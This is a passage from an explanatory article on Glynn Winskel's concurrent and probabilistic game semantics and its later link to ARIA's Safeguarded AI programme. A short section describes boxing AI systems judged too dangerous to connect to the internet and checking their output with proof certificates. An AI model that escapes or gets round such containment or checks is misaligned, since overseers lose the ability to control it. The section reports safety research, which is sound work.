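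| Opponent waits for Player | t only after g | Lost: the user's clock ticks regardless |
| Player waits for Player | g only after l | Lost: the relay may deliver g first |
| Opponent waits for Opponent | r only after t | Lost: the user can send r to the relay at any time |

Rideau and Winskel therefore required a strategy to be *innocent*, meaning that the only direct dependencies it may add to the game's own are ones that make a Player move wait for an Opponent move. Castellan and colleagues call this condition courtesy.

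They also required it to be *receptive*: whenever the game allows Opponent to move, the strategy must have exactly one matching event. A server with no event for r fails, since the relay would accept the request anyway. So does a server with two conflicting copies of r, since the user only sends one. Rideau and Winskel proved that composition with copycat leaves a strategy unchanged, up to a renaming of events, exactly when the strategy is receptive and innocent. This is a good way to define strategies, because the conditions follow from what composition requires rather than from intuition about fair play.

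The "renaming of events" makes the resulting structure a bicategory, in which the usual laws of composition hold only up to isomorphism. *Distributed strategies made easy* (2017) gives a simpler version that keeps only part of the information about how a strategy branches, and so forms an ordinary category.

The theory generalises three earlier ones. In 1999 Samson Abramsky and Paul-André Melliès described concurrent strategies as operators on a domain of positions. Melliès and Samuel Mimram recast them as sets of plays, and Claudia Faggian and Mauro Piccolo as partial orders. All three theories covered only deterministic strategies, roughly those in which Player never makes an arbitrary choice. When every move is Player's, the deterministic strategies are Gérard Berry's stable functions, which Winskel had studied in his thesis.

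Familiar facts about games need extra assumptions when the games are concurrent. Donald Martin proved that in a sequential game with reasonable (technically, Borel) winning conditions, one player always has a winning strategy. But if Player and Opponent race to press a single button, and whoever presses it wins, neither has a winning strategy. In 2013 Julian Gutierrez and Winskel proved that Martin's result still holds for concurrent games if there are no such races and no move of one player is concurrent with infinitely many moves of the other. They also showed that neither assumption can be dropped.

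### Adding probability

Suppose the server grants a request with probability 0.9 and denies it with probability 0.05. A probabilistic strategy represents this by assigning each finite configuration x of S a number v(x), the probability that the play gets at least as far as x, given the Opponent moves in x.

| Configuration | v |
|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 |
| {r} | 1 |
| {r, g} | 0.9 |
| {r, d} | 0.05 |

Player cannot know how likely Opponent is to make a request, so Opponent's moves never change v, and the value 1 for {r} does not mean that a request is certain. For the same reason, {r, g, t} has the value 0.9, like {r, g}. The chance of a grant can depend on the clock only if g causally depends on t.

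The remaining 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05 is the probability that the server never answers. If it were 0, the server would answer with probability 1. Probabilities therefore partly fill the gap Winskel had tried to fill with "restless" events in his thesis.

A leftover of this kind must never be negative. For two conflicting moves that only means that their probabilities add up to at most 1, but compatible moves can overlap. Say the server writes the log entry with probability 0.8. Since 0.9 and 0.8 add up to 1.7, the server must do both with probability at least 0.7. If v({r, g, l}) were 0.6, the probability of neither would be 1 − 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.6 = −0.1. The general condition, as stated by Winskel, in *On Probabilistic Distributed Strategies*, is that whenever x₁, …, xₙ each extend y by Player moves alone,

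v(y) − Σ v(xᵢ) + Σ v(xᵢ ∪ xⱼ) − Σ v(xᵢ ∪ xⱼ ∪ xₖ) + … ≥ 0,

where the sums run over distinct pairs, triples and so on, and leave out any union that is not a configuration. The left-hand side is the probability of reaching y but none of the xᵢ, given Opponent's moves.

When both sides make probabilistic choices, their probabilities multiply. If the user sends a request half the time, the play ends in a grant with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, a denial with probability 0.025, an unanswered request with probability 0.025, and no request with probability 0.5.

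Probability exposed a previously unnoticed weakness in the model. In one example, two guards each watch one door and share an alarm bell. Opponent may open either door or both, and Player wins if the bell rings exactly when at least one door opens. Player should always win by having each guard ring the bell on seeing their own door open. But the model needs two conflicting copies of the bell, one for each cause, and if both doors open, the probabilities of the two copies can add up to at most 1. Neither guard can see the other door, so these probabilities are the same when only one door opens. The best Player can do is give each copy a probability of one half, which wins only half the time against an Opponent who opens one door at random.

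Winskel had known event structures with alternative causes since the 1980s, but hiding an event in one of them can produce a structure that no longer belongs to the same class. With Marc de Visme he found a kind of structure that avoids this problem. Its basic elements are causes, and an equivalence relation marks which of them are causes of the same event. For example, if two guards can each cause a bell to ring, both can act at once and the bell still rings only once.

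### What the theory has been good for

Most applications so far are to programming languages. *Continuous probability distributions in concurrent games*, for example, gives a semantics to PCF, the language from the last part of Winskel's thesis, extended so that programs can draw random real numbers. In *Making Concurrency Functional* (2022), Winskel uses concurrent games to connect functional programming, where a program turns an input into an output, with computation that reacts to its environment as it runs.

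*Distributed Games and Strategies* (Winskel, 2016) handles quantum computation by labelling each event with an operator that either changes a quantum system or tests it. The operators of concurrent events must commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. A configuration is then an experiment that people could carry out in several places at once. In logic, the ECSYM project produced an account of classical proofs as strategies. It also began a "structural" game theory, which builds optimal strategies for large games from optimal strategies for their parts. At that stage, this worked only for games in which every play is finite.

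Winskel thought distributed games could make "revolutionary changes" to how people think about computing systems, though he added that this would need significant demonstrations of their use in programming, verification and logic. The examples above show that the theory can describe many things, but they are weaker evidence that it helps anyone build or check a real system. The protocol work of 2001 is arguably still more convincing evidence of that.

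### The difficulty of symmetry

Programs often use the same input more than once, and a proof may use the same assumption many times. To allow this, a game A has to become a game !A with infinitely many copies of each move. A program that uses copies 1 and 2 of its input should count as the same as one that uses copies 7 and 12, but they are different event structures. Many of the standard techniques for programming languages fail because of differences like this.

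The solution is to specify which configurations are essentially the same. A symmetry is a collection of one-to-one matchings between the events of configurations. It contains the identity matchings, as well as any matching obtained by reversing its members, composing them or restricting them to smaller configurations. If a configuration x matches a configuration y and x gains events, then y can also gain events so that the matching extends to the larger configurations. This last condition is a form of bisimulation and comes from the work on open maps.

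Adding symmetry complicates the theory considerably. Strategies interact if they agree on the middle game up to symmetry, copycat has to allow for symmetry too, and there are several competing notions of when two strategies are equivalent. In 2016 Winskel described a strengthened receptivity and innocence as necessary and sufficient for copycat to act as an identity. Paquet and Winskel corrected this in *Concurrent Strategies as Street Fibrations* (2026), stating that the known conditions are sufficient but that not all of them are necessary.

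By then Winskel had also surveyed the whole subject in *Distributed Strategies—Past and Future*, for the newsletter of SIGLOG, an association for logic in computing. The newsletter's editor, Gorla (2025), called the survey "very instructive" in *Newsletter April 2025*.

Winskel and his former doctoral student Hugo Paquet found exact conditions for a strong and a weak notion of equivalence. Their main result, on the weak notion, extends a description of strategies without symmetry. In that description, a map σ from S to the game is a strategy exactly when undoing Player moves or adding Opponent moves from any state of S, in any way the game allows, always leads to a single state of S. Mathematicians call such a map a discrete fibration. With symmetry, the new state need only lie over a position symmetric to the intended one, and the map is then a Street fibration, named after the Australian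 mathematician Ross Street.

This description also makes it easier to translate strategies into profunctors, a generalisation of relations that ECSYM had started from. A profunctor records all the ways an input can go with an output, while a relation records only whether it does. The translation preserves symmetry but does not fully preserve composition. Profunctors don't record the order in which things happen, so two of them can combine where the corresponding strategies would deadlock.

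## Strathclyde, Huawei, Queen Mary and the link to AI safety, since 2020

Winskel retired from Cambridge in 2020 and held three new posts by the end of 2021. He became a professor at Strathclyde, in Glasgow. On 1 October 2020 he also joined the University of Copenhagen's computer science department (DIKU), where, according to the Royal Society, he is an adjunct professor. The department hoped he would help build up its research on quantum computing. From 2021 to 2024 he was Chief Scientist at Huawei, the Chinese technology company. He seems to have been based in Scotland, since the slides for a talk he gave in March 2022 are signed "Huawei Edinburgh".

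The date of his move to Queen Mary University of London is less clear. The university's *Past Events* page lists a seminar he gave there on probabilistic event structures on 28 February 2025, but he could have given it as a visitor. He was using a Queen Mary address by that September, when he published *Quantum Petri Nets with Quantum Event Structure semantics* (2025) with Joachim, de Visme and colleagues. The Centre for Fundamentals of AI and Computational Theory lists his publications but gives no job title or start date. Strathclyde's staff page still listed him as a professor in November 2025, so either he held both posts or the page was out of date.

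### Election to the Royal Society

The Royal Society (2024) announced Winskel's election on 16 May, in a group of more than 90 new fellows and members. The grounds it gave begin with event structures and their uses, which include the analysis of "relaxed memory" in chip design. To save time, a processor may let memory reads and writes take effect out of program order, and two cores may receive the same two writes in opposite orders. A single sequence of steps describes this badly, but an event structure can specify just the orderings that the chip guarantees.

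The Royal Society also credits Winskel with a foundation in category theory for models of interactive computation, which "otherwise separate research communities" have adopted, and with a unifying notion of strategy for distributed games. It adds that the games yield ways to program winning and optimal strategies "almost incidentally". This is probably the least developed achievement on the list.

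### Functions as a special kind of strategy

While at Huawei, Winskel showed that several constructions from functional programming are special cases of concurrent strategies. One is the lens, a pair of functions that run in opposite directions:

f : A₁ → B₁ and g : A₁ × B₂ → A₂.

A neural network layer has this shape during training. The function f turns the layer's input into its output. The function g takes the same input and an error signal from the next layer, and computes the error signal for the previous layer.

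Winskel obtained lenses by restricting what moves may depend on. In each game, Player's moves have level 1 and Opponent's have level 2, and a move may depend only on moves at its own level or below. With the players' roles in A reversed as usual, a strategy from game A to game B receives A₁ and B₂ and produces B₁ and A₂. B₁ has level 1, so it can depend on A₁ but not on B₂, while A₂ has level 2 and can depend on both. A deterministic strategy between two such games is therefore exactly a lens. With winning conditions added, these strategies coincide with a method Kurt Gödel devised for interpreting proofs in arithmetic as functions.

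### The Safeguarded AI programme

A research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) links Winskel's work to AI safety. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, was concerned with AI systems that are too dangerous to connect to the internet but not too clever to contain. He proposed keeping such a system in a box and using it only to develop special-purpose agents, each with a safety guarantee for a particular use (quoted in Baez, *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, 2025).

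Each guarantee has three parts:

- a world model, which is a formal description of the agent's surroundings;
- a safety specification, which sets out what must or must not happen, and with what probability;
- a proof certificate, an argument that a computer can check efficiently, showing that the agent's controller meets the specification in that world model.

If the check succeeds, nobody needs to trust the AI system that designed the controller, but they still need to trust the world model, because the proof covers only what the model allows. ARIA therefore wants models that "soundly over-approximate" the world, meaning they allow everything that can really happen and perhaps more.

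ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) covers a two-day meeting in Birmingham that March on TA1.1, the programme's theory strand. According to ARIA, the researchers had to define languages in which teams of people, and later AI systems, could write world models, probabilistic specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. Each language needed a formal semantics and a syntax, including operations for building large models from smaller ones and a file format that supports version control. ARIA wanted the result as a single document about as long as a dissertation.

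### "Event Structures as World Models"

ARIA lists 22 projects under TA1.1. Alex Kavvos, who works on programming languages, type theory and category theory at the University of Bristol, leads one of them, "Event Structures as World Models".

There is no public evidence that Winskel takes part in the project. ARIA's account of the programme names Kavvos but not Winskel. It lists only project leaders, so this doesn't rule out an informal role, but the 2026 paper by Paquet and Winskel has no acknowledgements that might show one. The project is best described as a use of the theory Winskel helped to found, and it isn't evidence of his views on AI risk.

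Two other project leaders have written papers with Winskel. Sam Staton of Oxford, who was on the ECSYM team, leads a project on categorical probability, and Nicola Gambino of Manchester leads one on profunctors. So Kavvos's project is probably not the only one in TA1.1 that draws on ideas Winskel worked on.

The mathematician John Baez, whose work on building large systems from parts helped inspire another TA1.1 project, declined to join the programme. In August 2025, when about 50 people from the programme met in Bristol, he wrote that he preferred to avoid AI and had "profoundly mixed emotions" about the programme. He agreed that helping with safeguards was on average safer than helping to make AI more powerful, but argued that category theorists could also stay out of AI altogether and work on something likely to do good, such as software for modelling epidemics. He admitted that this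 might not be enough, since people could reuse such mathematics for AI and were more or less doing so already.

Matteo Capucci, who leads a TA1.1 project, replied that the work was really "next-gen control theory", with uses such as balancing electricity grids. He accepted that mathematics this abstract can't exclude harmful uses, but saw that as a reason to take part, promote good applications and be politically active. He thought withdrawing from practical concerns would waste the resources that society gives to mathematicians. He and Baez disagree mainly about what a mathematician should do when nobody can control how a theory is used. Baez was undecided between steering his work towards good uses and avoiding powerful applied mathematics.

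### How well event structures fit the task

ARIA has published little about Kavvos's project beyond its title, so one can judge the fit only from the theory, much of which fits well. The controller can be modelled as a strategy for Player, its surroundings as Opponent, and the safety specification as a winning condition, which lists the configurations that count as a win. A strategy is winning if every play that Player cannot extend ends in one of these configurations. Winskel also defines a winning strategy from game A to game B as one that guarantees a win in B whenever there is a win in A. Such strategies compose, so engineers could prove parts of a system safe separately and combine the proofs. The access levels used for lenses could limit a controller to what its sensors detect.

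Probability is harder. Suppose that a fault f on a power line should open two circuit breakers, b₁ and b₂. Each opens with probability 0.99, and neither depends on the other. The specification requires at least one to open with probability 0.999. In a probabilistic strategy, as with the server's grant and log entry, the chance that neither opens after a fault is

1 − 0.99 − 0.99 + v({f, b₁, b₂}),

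where v({f, b₁, b₂}) is the probability that both open. The theory allows any value from 0.98 to 0.99 here:

| How the breakers fail | Both open | Neither opens | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0.98 | 0 | Met |
| Statistically independent | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | Met |
| Always together, from a shared flaw | 0.99 | 0.01 | Not met |

The events and their dependencies are the same in all three rows. An event structure makes causal independence explicit, but causally independent events can still be statistically dependent, and that affects whether this system is safe. If the engineers know only that each breaker works 99 per cent of the time, a sound model has to allow the whole range, so nobody can prove that the specification holds.

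Imprecise probability, which means reasoning with a range of probabilities instead of a single number, is one of the kinds of expertise that ARIA brought together for TA1.1. Probabilistic strategies only partly support this, since a move has either an exact probability or none. Winskel had worked on mixing probability with unknown choices since at least 2006, when he and Daniele Varacca published *Distributing probability over non-determinism*. In the breaker example, a modeller could let Opponent choose secretly between the first and last rows of the table. That works, but the model then needs separate copies of the breaker events for each choice.

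The proofs also have to be easy to check. The formula needs a term for every set of breakers that might open together, so it grows from four terms for two breakers to more than a billion for 30. Joachim and colleagues noted the same problem in quantum event structures, where checking a similar condition can involve exponentially many cases. They proposed attaching the quantum operations to individual events, and gave an almost local test for the condition. A similar approach might help with world models. A controller that runs in a loop also produces infinitely many events, so one would have to store the model in a finite form, such as a Petri net, and unfold it as needed.

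Continuous quantities are a further difficulty, because an event either has or has not happened, while a temperature changes gradually. In the 2022 talk, Winskel described a general way to attach values to moves, which he had developed with Pierre Clairambault and Marc de Visme. When play goes from configuration x to a larger configuration y, the strategy applies a map

Q(x) ⊗ H(Opponent's new moves) → H(Player's new moves) ⊗ Q(y).

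Here H gives the type of value that each move carries, Q(x) is the type of the information stored at x, and ⊗ puts types side by side. If the maps are smooth functions, a thermostat can set its heater to a level that varies smoothly with the temperature it reads. If the maps are random processes, moves can carry numbers drawn from a continuous distribution.

This covers what a digital controller does at each step, but not what happens in between. A modeller could add a clock tick every second and attach a map that computes the next temperature from a differential equation. A specification that the temperature must never exceed 90 degrees would then apply only at the ticks, and showing that the temperature stays within the limit between them would require a separate proof.

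Imprecise probability does not fit this construction easily, because the construction needs maps for which the order of two unconnected steps makes no difference. Suppose one step tosses a fair coin and the other picks heads or tails by some unknown process. If the pick comes after the toss, the model has to allow for a pick that always matches the coin. If the pick comes first, the two match half the time. The usual representation of imprecise probability, by sets of probability distributions, therefore gives different results for the two orders, even though neither step is meant to affect the other. The extensions supply continuous distributions and smooth functions, but combining them with imprecise probabilities and continuous time in a world model would need new theory.

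### The change of direction

ARIA changed the programme while this work was under way. ARIA says the original plan included £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning side. In late 2025 it dropped this part and decided to expand the mathematical tools instead. It reasoned that general AI systems were improving so fast that better tools for them would achieve more than specialised systems of its own. ARIA also wrote that this progress had disproved the programme's assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

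It then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids and made cybersecurity the main application. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. ARIA published a revised thesis in May 2026 and has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure.

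This change probably makes event structures more suitable, because software and network protocols work in discrete steps, so continuous dynamics matter less. Winskel's work on security protocols in 2001 shows that events can support proofs of this kind.

The contracts, funding and objectives of the TA1 projects did not change. In August 2026 ARIA listed "Event Structures as World Models" as active, although seven of the 22 theory projects had closed. It is not clear how long the project will run. The University of Bristol lists three research projects led by Kavvos, the last of which ends in September 2026, but it does not give their titles, so this project may or may not be one of them.
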